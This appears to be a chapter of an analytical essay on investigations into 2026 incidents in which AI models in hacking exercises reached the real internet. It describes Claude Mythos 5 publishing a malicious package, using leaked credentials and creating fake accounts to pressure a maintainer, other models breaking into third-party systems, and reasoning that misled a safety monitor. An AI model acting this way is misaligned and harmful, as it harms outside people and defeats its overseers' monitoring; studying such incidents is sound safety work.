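The middle row matters most for recklessness, but the evidence for it would still be incomplete. The edit might have missed a second representation of the van, through which the van still affected the driving decision. An edit can also produce activations that never occur in normal operation. The random weights in the Sokoban experiment show that a crude disturbance can sometimes have the desired effect.

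Herrmann and Levinstein also point out that the effect a belief should have depends on the model's goals. More accurate beliefs help both a model trying to tell the truth and one trying to deceive, but the two will write different things. To judge whether an edit had the effect that changing a belief should have, an investigator therefore needs some idea of what the agent was trying to do. The same problem arose for the intention quotient with the careful car and the hostile one.

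None of these experiments combined a probe for a specific danger, known error rates in comparable situations and an edit at the moment of a real unsafe action. Probes also detect only what someone trained them to detect, and investigators studying Claude Mythos 5 turned to two newer tools, natural language autoencoders and the template lens.

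## Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious software package

Some time between April and July 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested the hacking skills of its language model Claude Mythos 5 in a *capture-the-flag* exercise. The model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercise, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the environment was connected to the real internet.

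The model worked alone, writing out its reasoning before each action. By about its 30th action it had found the open connection, and by its 70th it had decided to publish a harmful software package that the fictional company's computers would install. It chose PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Opening an account there took more than a thousand further actions, some of them spent looking for a phone number and the money to pay for one.

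The model published the package at around action 1,400, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The run ended at action 1,881, when the session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

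The prompt put no limits on where the model could look for the flag, so the model did not break an explicit rule. An investigator has to establish whether it knew it might be harming people outside the exercise.

### Two verdicts from the same company

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says that the incident happened because Mythos 5 falsely believed that the registry was part of the simulation. It describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim about the belief as fact, saying that the model uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

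The July account already contained evidence hard to reconcile with this verdict. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates for its connections, and because it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as a sign that the systems were staged. The certificates and the date were both genuine. Forkast, a news site, accepted that the infrastructure had failed but objected that the behavioural data "tells a more complicated story".

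Anthropic changed its position in two steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it suspected "motivated reasoning" but still listed as an open question whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and to a second form of misalignment, recklessness, by which it meant a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm.

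Both verdicts come from Anthropic, which made the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already urged independent investigations into the motives behind such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It has since agreed to investigate these incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees, but had apparently published no findings by early December 2026. METR did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October, but that review relied on the risk report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. The best available evidence is therefore Anthropic's September assessment, which used four methods, and the transcript of the run, which Anthropic has released.

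### Chain of thought

Anthropic's main method was to read the model's actions and the reasoning it wrote before each one. In only three cases, or about 1% of actions, did Mythos 5 clearly describe new evidence as a sign of the real internet. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question. (These percentages probably cover only part of the run's 1,881 actions, since three is about 1% of 270.) One of the three cases came at action 81, when the model wrote that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it considered whether it was about to attack real systems and concluded with fair confidence that it was in a simulation.

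Anthropic then showed each output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. So the model could recognise the signs of a real system, and Anthropic concludes that the context of the run biased how it interpreted them.

The gap between 1% and 79% does not establish bias on its own. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model did not have to comment. The copies also lacked the prompt, which said there was no internet access. Anthropic had argued in July that a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence against a simulation, because designers often include realistic details.

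Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 that the environment is simulated, and each realistic output is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent outputs, the odds are 3⁷ to 99, or about 22 to 1, that the internet is real. But if the designers could have reproduced every detail, each output is equally likely either way, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation. Mythos 5's confidence was reasonable only if it had reason to expect an almost perfect replica of large parts of the internet, which seems implausible for a hacking exercise. Anthropic could have separated reasonable trust in the prompt from bias by also giving the copies the original prompt, but not the record of the model's own actions.

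Other passages suggest that the model did not much care whether its environment was real. In five cases it reacted to signs of realism by remarking that its next step would succeed either way, though none of these steps was harmful in itself. It also never systematically tested whether the environment was real, despite having well over a thousand actions in which to do so. When the security firms' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

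A chain of thought can also mislead its readers. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In July, Anthropic's own investigators had drawn much the same conclusion from the same text. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

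### Follow-up questions

For the second method, Anthropic cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the model's answers. One question was whether its actions might affect real systems. The table shows the share of answers that acknowledged this possibility alongside what the model was doing at the time.

| Actions | What the model was doing | Answers acknowledging possible real-world impact |
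|---|---|---|
| 60 to 85 | adopting the plan | peak of about 88% shortly after adoption |
| up to 170 | trying to open accounts | about 60% |
| 250 to 870 | looking for a phone number and money, among other things | about 5% to 25% |
| 870 to 1,690 | publishing the package and using the leaked credentials | close to zero |
| 1,690 to 1,881 | preparing another package | about 40%, then about 30% |

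The changes at actions 870 and 1,690 coincide with *compactions*, which replace a transcript that has become too long with a shorter version. Acknowledgement fell to almost nothing after the first and jumped after the second. A compaction adds no evidence about the internet, so the answers must have depended partly on what the shorter transcript still contained.

A figure of 88% means that 88% of the answers admitted some possibility of real impact, not that Mythos 5 considered real impact 88% likely. These answers were usually hedges, such as a 10% chance. At action 81, close to the peak, the model gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it replied that the 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the true figure was 1% to 2% or less.

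That revision looks suspicious. An agent that cares 50 times as much about avoiding real harm as about completing the exercise should stop if the probability of harm is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should stop at an estimate of 5% but not at 1%, and the only thing that had changed between the two answers was that someone had pointed out the conflict. The same pattern appeared more widely. When Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, in 56% of cases it switched to claiming certainty that the environment was simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%.

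In the same answer, the model said it would abort if it met identity checks that looked genuine. In the original run, it spent hundreds of actions trying to get around a demand for a phone number. The exchange took place in a separate branch, so the model in the original run had made no such promise, but the comparison is a reason to give little weight to what a model says it would do.

Acknowledgement rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic told the model that its answer was a private note which the operators would not read. This suggests that the model was holding back some of its doubts. But a promise of privacy may itself hint that there is something to confess, and 73% of the private answers still contained no admission. Acknowledgement was slightly lower immediately after dangerous actions (13%) than after others (17%), which is weak evidence of rationalisation.

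The method's main weakness is that asking a question can create the thought it is supposed to measure. A model that has not considered real systems for 500 actions has to consider them once someone asks. Anthropic also found that "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from a pointed question about the internet. The contradictions are still informative whatever the wording, because if the model gives 5% and then 1% on the same evidence, at least one answer is not an honest report of a settled belief.

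### Resampling

Anthropic resampled the model by editing the evidence at a chosen point in the transcript and running the model again from there. Another language model then classified what it did. This method does not rely on the model's self-reports. It is a counterfactual query like those in the simulated car crashes, but it produces frequencies instead of proofs.

The team reran the model from action 58, when it was exploring its connections and had not yet done any harm, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. At each point they inserted cues that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details, or cues that they were fake, and let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, the cues that the systems were real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside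 its sandbox stayed at about 45%. At action 58, the share in which it acted outside its sandbox varied between 74% and 89%, and the cues had no clear effect. In one rerun the model wrote that it seemed to be looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

The model did change its behavior when Anthropic added a much blunter cue, a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these reruns it never uploaded the package by its original route, and in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

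This result supports the July verdict under Sahbane and colleagues' definition of functional belief. Mythos 5 acted as though the registry was simulated, and an explicit statement that the registry was real changed its behavior. This makes it unlike the impatient car at the junction, which would have entered regardless of what it perceived.

But the milder cues had almost no effect on its actions, and there are at least three explanations for this:

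- The cues made the model mention the possibility more often but hardly changed how probable it considered it. In a follow-up question after the reruns, only 17% of answers acknowledged a possible real-world impact, compared with 10% without added cues, and the margins of error overlap.
- The model did consider it fairly probable that the registry was real, but would stop only when this was nearly certain. That would be reckless.
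- The model would go ahead as long as it had an excuse. An explicit statement removes the excuse as well as the doubt, so the model's behaviour would be the same as if it had sincerely believed in the simulation.

The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations because they measured how often the model mentioned a possibility, not how much weight the model gave it. Anthropic could have asked the model for probabilities, decisions and bets at each strength of cue, as Smolin and Wilder did in their study of degrees of belief, and found the probability at which the model stops. Even then, the third explanation would be hard to rule out.

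Another experiment suggests that belief about the simulation was only part of the cause. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% when one turn followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. The reminder contained no information about whether the internet was real, and the model could still read it three turns later. Anthropic describes this as momentum, because the model's recent activity seems to override the instruction.

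The reruns could not reproduce the original environment exactly, because a Claude model had to invent some of the responses from outside systems. They also began partway through the run, so the model was continuing a record of its earlier behaviour. The absolute rates depend on how the classifier defines an action. In a separate comparison of models, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of single-turn reruns from action 67, whereas it acted outside the sandbox in 45% of the five-turn reruns, presumably because the two experiments counted different things. Differences between conditions within one experiment are more reliable than the absolute rates.

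### Activation readings

The fourth method uses two tools that examine the model's activations. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary English, so it can reveal things nobody thought to look for, unlike a probe trained to detect one particular feature. With the *template lens*, or T-lens, researchers average the activations that precede a single word, such as "perhaps", in a large collection of texts, then measure how closely the model's current activation resembles that average.

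Anthropic looked for doubts that the model had not written down. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the T-lens detected words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The NLA results were more suggestive. Of 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) carried a signal amounting to "this is real", although the surrounding text did not question the simulation. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe page.

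"Real" is ambiguous, however. A player in a simulated town might call a door real because it opens, unlike one painted on a wall. Similarly, "real" in the NLA's output may only mean that the page works and isn't an error message. The NLA can also confabulate, and it might add the word from general knowledge, since Stripe is a well-known company. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the same signal appears when the model is in an actual simulation. If that figure were also 19%, the 44 cases would be no evidence of hidden doubt.

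Anthropic also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which the model had described its actions as harmless. For 103 of them (4%), the NLA repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the NLA may only have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued afterwards.

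Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own, though they agree with an earlier finding. In its system card for Mythos 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, the company reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals and that its activations indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. But that finding concerned other situations, and being aware of breaking a norm is different from being aware that a registry is real.

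Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. For a question about belief, the resampling results seem to deserve more weight, because the first two methods depend on the model reporting its own state accurately, which is in doubt here.

### Adopting the plan or publishing the package

The verdict depends heavily on when an investigator assesses the model's belief. Around action 70, Mythos 5 was adopting a plan that it would soon describe as unacceptable if the internet was real, and it often admitted that the internet might be. An investigator who looked only at this moment would probably conclude that the model disregarded a risk. When it published the package some 1,300 actions later, it almost never admitted that the internet might be real, so an investigator who looked only at publication would probably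 conclude that it held a false belief.

Criminal law generally requires the state of mind to be present at the time of the harmful act. This favours judging Mythos 5's belief at publication, since adopting a plan harms nobody. But that would reward an agent for talking itself out of its doubts, like the car that switched off its radio and so missed the message about the truck's speed. Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition of responsibility avoids this by searching the whole history for a moment when the agent could still have prevented the harm, given what it knew. At action 82, Mythos 5 had identified the possible harm and could have tested its surroundings or chosen another approach. It had not run that test when it formed whatever belief it held at action 1,400.

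The rise in acknowledgement around action 70 may reflect the model's understanding of what its plan would do to real systems, combined with a doubt it had all along, rather than a change in its belief about the internet. Before it had a plan, it had done nothing that could harm anyone, so there was no impact to acknowledge.

The model's preparation of another package deserves more attention than it has received, because it is the only late stage of the run in which the model admitted doubt while working on a harmful project. By then, 15 systems had installed the first package and the model had used a real company's credentials. After the second compaction, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in 30% to 40% of answers, but it continued until the session timed out.

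### Knowledge, recklessness or sincere error

Knowledge is the hardest of the Model Penal Code's grades of fault to support. Mythos 5 would have had to be aware that the registry was real, or that this was highly probable, without actually believing otherwise. The NLA signals are weak evidence that it was. The model's low stated probabilities and its reaction to an explicit statement are better evidence that it was not.

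Sincere error is more plausible than the September verdict might suggest. Anthropic's prompt had told Mythos 5 that there was no internet, and its training had involved many simulated websites. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model had excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by arguing that the environment was simulated, which was true in those episodes. A habit of assuming it was in a simulation would explain much of its reasoning, without supposing that it secretly knew the environment was real. Even a sincere error would be negligent by the Code's standard, because a model that takes hundreds of actions to try to obtain a phone number and money has ample reason to check who is at the other end.

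Recklessness fits the early part of the run best. The model had written that the act would be unacceptable if the internet was real, and it was only "fairly confident" that the internet was not real. The remaining risk may have been small, but the possible harm extended to anyone who installed the package, and the only benefit was a flag in an exercise. The case for recklessness is incomplete because the 5% estimate came from a branch in which someone had asked for it, so nobody knows whether the model had any such figure in mind during the original run. Anthropic's use of "recklessness" does not settle the matter, because Anthropic means a tendency to pursue a task despite possible harm, which does not require awareness of the risk.

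Anthropic later tried to reproduce the behaviour in a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of those runs it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. It never did serious harm while stating that both were real. The model may harm only what it believes to be fake, or it may conclude that something is fake whenever it needs to do harm. These runs can't show which explanation is correct, partly because the environment was in fact fake, as the model believed.

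The misconfiguration probably isn't the whole explanation either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the same model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in a separate evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, where internet access was deliberate.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating such incidents, distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knows it is violating the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realising it. Mythos 5 does not fit neatly into either category, because it raised the right question, dismissed it on poor grounds and then rarely raised it again. According to the essay, a model may also hold a belief at one point in its text and not at another, or contain one mechanism that drives an action and another that represents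 disapproval of it. If so, there may be no single fact about what Mythos 5 believed over 1,881 actions. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### What a formal specification would have needed

The four methods estimate how often one model does something from a few points in one transcript, which is not formal verification. No existing tool could prove a property of all runs of a model this large, and even with such a tool, Anthropic would first have had to decide which property to prove.

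The closest match to the cruise-control property would be "always, if the agent publishes a package, it believes that the registry is simulated". A checker would need a proxy for that belief. If it used the model's written statements, the run would probably pass, since the model kept writing that the registry was simulated. If it used functional belief, the run would probably also pass, because of the effect of the explicit statement. If it used the NLA, the run might fail, but the NLA's rate of false alarms is unknown. The formula permits publication even when the agent's belief is false, so it would not protect the 15 systems that installed the package.

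A stricter rule would use informational knowledge and allow the agent to publish only if it *knows* that the registry belongs to the exercise. Whether the checker approved the publication would then depend on the engineers' model of the environment. If they modelled the environment as they had intended it, with no outside connection, the registry would be simulated in every reachable state, so the agent would automatically know this and the checker would approve the publication. If they added the possibility of a faulty configuration that could produce the same outputs, the agent would no longer know that the registry was simulated, and the rule would forbid it to publish. The Autosub6000 results depended on the engineers' model in the same way.

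The most practical specification lists the permitted hosts and requires that the agent never contact any other, without mentioning belief. In its August post, Anthropic asked the organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not there is a connection, whereas the model had to guess what followed when the claim "You do not have internet access" turned out to be false. A simple program could check the log against the list of permitted hosts and would have found a violation by about action 30.

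In the scope reminder experiment, Mythos 5 ignored a reminder after only three turns in 60% of reruns, which suggests that an instruction alone would not be enough. The rule needs something outside the model to enforce it, such as a gateway that blocks all other hosts. A gateway is a small program that engineers can verify with existing methods, but they also have to make sure it is the only way out.

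A host list would have prevented the harm, but it would not help an investigator decide whether the model had been reckless. For that, the specification would have to name a proposition, a probability and a duty to check. One version is "if the agent gives a probability of at least 1% to the registry being real, it does not publish until it has run a test that could reveal this". Checking this rule against a finished log of 1,881 actions would be trivial if the log contained the probability at each step. Mythos 5 did not record these probabilities, and the estimates investigators have come from questions it was asked outside the run.

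## Other incidents: a mistaken belief, an assumed permission and a case with two investigations

Another model ran many tests and misread the results, so a duty to run a test before acting would not have stopped it. Anthropic uses this general-purpose research model internally and considers it about as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic's September assessment covers this case and two others besides the malicious package. All of them happened in capture-the-flag exercises whose prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

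### A careful test and a wrong conclusion

The research model worked on its assigned target for about 470 actions, until the target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the missing target, the model reached the public internet and used roughly 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) trying to work out whether it was real. It found genuine security certificates, but a well-known public storage area was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into systems belonging to unrelated third parties.

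During these tests the model interpreted 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the other 7%. A separate copy that saw the same items one at a time interpreted 66% as real. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because the research model had itself considered the question. But some items made sense only in context. For example, one reply seemed too fast because the model knew the reply had to pass through a relay, which a copy that saw only the reply may not have known. Part of the gap could therefore come from missing information rather than bias.

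When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not a fluke. When asked whether its reasoning had been biased, the model at least partly agreed in every answer, but this is weak evidence because the question had already described how lopsided the reasoning was. Stronger evidence is that in 28% of answers the model went on to conclude that the internet was real, although nobody had given it any new facts about the internet.

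The research model would therefore have met the duty to test that was suggested for Mythos 5. A better rule would also require someone else to read the results. Even having a fresh copy of the same model read them might have helped.

### One stop in eighteen reruns

At action 1,238, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. Read on its own, the transcript is good evidence of a sincere false belief, since the model changed its behaviour as soon as it learned it was wrong.

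Anthropic then reran the model from this point for up to ten actions at a time, sometimes changing the evidence or inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning.

| Change | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company details made to look fake | 0% |
| Inserted thought: the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Inserted thought: neutral | 14% |
| Inserted thought: the situation is real | 100% |

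The model therefore usually saw the real company's name and carried on. Stopping was the exception, and the original run happened to contain it.

In the last row, the model always stopped once its reasoning contained the conclusion that the target was real. So in most of the other reruns it probably never drew that conclusion from the company's name, a failure closer to unused data than to a disregarded risk. The inserted thought also passes the test for idle beliefs. Its effect is very large even against the 14% for a neutral thought, which is a fairer baseline than 5.5%. It is unclear whether the sentence worked by changing the model's estimate of the risk, since training may simply have taught the model to stop after writing sentences like that.

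Other results are equally consistent with a sincere mistake and a convenient one. The model said no in 225 of 300 answers when asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It continued anyway in 210 of those 225 cases, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it did. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the original targets, but it always looked for others that might be simulated.

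Some of the pressure on the model to find a target seems to have arisen because it had no way to quit. When Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, the model gave up in every rerun that started just after its target had shut down, and in 40% of those that started while it was deliberating about the internet.

How reassuring the original stop is depends on how the chances of stopping combine over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is right. Either way, the reruns show what the model tends to do but, like the extra sequences in the pedestrian case, provide little evidence about the original run.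 They do not make the model's recognition of the company in that run any less genuine.

### A real target and an assumed permission

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it came across a real company with almost the same name. It broke into the real company's systems, downloaded user records and deleted an account. The model made the same mistake about that company in four separate runs, and Anthropic studied the most aggressive run in depth.

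Opus 4.7 did not think the company was simulated. Its reasoning described a real website with real users. When Anthropic interrupted the attack at various points to ask whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time and was otherwise unsure. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure. It apparently assumed that the organisers had an arrangement with the company, because the website was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.

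When the questioner asked, in a third question, what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 47% to a real company working with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to it. A 25% chance of breaking into a stranger's systems is a substantial risk to take for a flag in an exercise. If the model had this estimate in mind when it acted, it was reckless about permission in the Model Penal Code's sense. But the estimate came from questioning, and the model's answers were inconsistent. In one reply it gave a 95% probability that it was authorised, reasoning that taking part in the exercise was itself authorisation. When the questioner asked who had granted this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded in every sample that it did not have permission.

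Unprompted, Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. This is closer to negligence, or to the case of the car that switched off its radio to avoid a check, though nothing indicates that Opus 4.7 avoided the question on purpose.

Anthropic also reran the attack with different clues:

| Added clue | Only read data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login or scanned | Any action |
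|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per row, which would mean the first two totals differ by one rerun. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, as one would expect of a model that already believed it, but clues about permission had a large effect.

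This is evidence that the agent functionally believed the attack was allowed, but it is weaker than it seems, because the notice and the message forbid the attack as well as providing evidence that it isn't allowed. An agent that had no view about permission and just obeyed the latest instruction would produce the same table. A better test would use a clue that removes the permission without forbidding anything, such as a list of the organisers' partners that omits the company.

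### Two formulas that do not imply each other

The formula considered for Mythos 5 generalises to "always, if the agent attacks a system, it believes that the system is simulated". A formula written after the Opus 4.7 incident might be "always, if the agent attacks a system, it believes that it has permission". The table applies both formulas and treats the agents' statements during the attack as their beliefs. The last two rows are invented.

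| Agent | Believes the system is simulated | Believes it has permission |
|---|---|---|
| Research model, before it recognised the company | holds | holds |
| Opus 4.7 | fails | holds |
| Agent that attacks the exercise's own scoring server, which it knows is off limits | holds | fails |
| Agent that attacks a real company it knows is off limits | fails | fails |

All four combinations are possible, so proving one formula neither proves nor disproves the other. Requiring at least one of them to hold would permit every agent except the last, but requiring both would forbid the work of a security tester whom a real company has hired.

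The permission formula is closer to what engineers need, but Opus 4.7 satisfies it. Permission is easier to verify than reality because somebody must have granted it. A specification can therefore require the agent to cite, before each attack, a message that names the system and allows access to it. Opus 4.7 had no such message to cite, and a simple program can check any citation against the log.

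In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried eight times to abandon the exercise with a command that did not work, and then broke into third-party systems. It treated the systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and whenever it was asked about authorisation, it said it had it. An investigator could easily have looked for the mistake Mythos 5 had made and found nothing, because none of the reasoning described the environment as simulated.

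### The British test of Mythos 5

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Mythos 5 and other models on two hacking exercises. This time the internet connection was deliberate, and AISI had not told the models to stay off it. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and, by Anthropic's count, affected real people or organisations in nine of them.

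In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through an unrelated open-source project. It submitted a harmful code change and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm. The model had described the people it was deceiving as "personas".

Nine runs in 43 is 21%. At that rate, AISI would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong if it had run the model only five times.

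In August AISI was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic and AISI each published an investigation on 23 October. Each did its own analysis, but they shared transcripts and discussed findings, and AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5 to classify the models' outputs. Their agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent investigations would be. METR is to carry out a third review.

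### What AISI found about belief

In AISI's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the team had Mythos 5 summarise its transcript just before it submitted the harmful code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the connection was to the live internet, that the maintainer was out of scope and that an attack would affect real people. Starting from each edited summary, they either let the model continue its task for 50 turns, with another model inventing the replies from outside systems, or asked it about the maintainer.

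After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it still prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 reruns. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in three of 25.

There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that Mythos 5 knew about the harm and did not care. First, the edited summary contradicted itself by still listing the attack on the maintainer among the next steps. A model resuming its task may follow the plan, while a model answering a question may attend to the facts. Second, as in the package incident, the question itself may prompt the thought. Järviniemi and colleagues tested several models in this way and found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked. The wording of the question also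 matters. Six of seven models often attacked where they would have said, if asked, that this would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5.

The evidence about the model's reasoning is stronger. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, all of which favoured carrying on. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was a bot. Many human programmers keep such files, so finding one should not change the odds that the maintainer was a bot. In 34% of its answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Mythos 5 produced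 more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability does not explain them.

The team then questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of an attack, with all 16 clarifications in place. The longer the attack lasted, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated. A classifier rated the model's observations during the attack as evidence against a simulation in 18 of the 25 runs and as evidence for one in a single run. The stated belief therefore mostly moved against the evidence, as one would expect if the attack was shaping the belief.

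### Where the two investigations differ

Järviniemi and colleagues are careful to write that Mythos 5 *stated* that people were simulated, and conclude that it probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". That leaves open whether it ended up with a sincere false belief. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe and found overreach and dishonesty. An agent can ignore a harm, in the ordinary sense, only if it has registered it, so the headline implies more about the model's belief than AISI's conclusion does. The dishonesty does not establish whether Mythos 5 believed the people were real, because a player in a game can lie to characters it knows are scripted.

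The two investigations also used different evidence. Anthropic examined the main transcript in detail and then the other eight. AISI concentrated on the main transcript, which it also used to test other models, and built 100 simulated exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. Anthropic's approach covers more of what Mythos 5 did in July, while AISI's is better suited to finding out how that model and others tend to behave.

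Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the newer models realised they were being tested. The results of AISI's simulated exercises show why this is hard to resolve:

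| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
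| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

A low rate is not always a good sign. GPT-5.5 never attacked an outsider, but mainly because it found or expected obstacles.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. In September, Anthropic had proposed that training explained a related trait, biased reasoning. It found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced such reasoning on a separate test.

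Mythos 5.1 attacked in only one of 300 runs, and a rough calculation limits how much *spoken* suspicion of a test could explain this. Suppose that suspicion always prevented an attack and that, without it, Mythos 5.1 would have attacked in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5.1 must then have been suspicious in more than 99% of its runs. If it mentioned a test noticeably less often than that, something else must have contributed. But a model can suspect a test without saying so in writing. When AISI asked Mythos 5 what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, whereas it had raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. Asking may again account for some of that difference.

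Replays of the real incidents are less exposed to this problem because their transcripts did not come from a staged test. When given the Mythos 5 transcript at the point where that model was about to commit to its plan, Opus 5 held back on the next turn every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time and Mythos 5 23% of the time. But Opus 5 almost never held back when given the research model's transcript at the point where that model turned to its neighbours. Anthropic cautions that one turn at the end of another model's transcript is a poor guide to what a model would do on its own. Still, the uneven results fit neither a general improvement nor a model that treats everything as a test.

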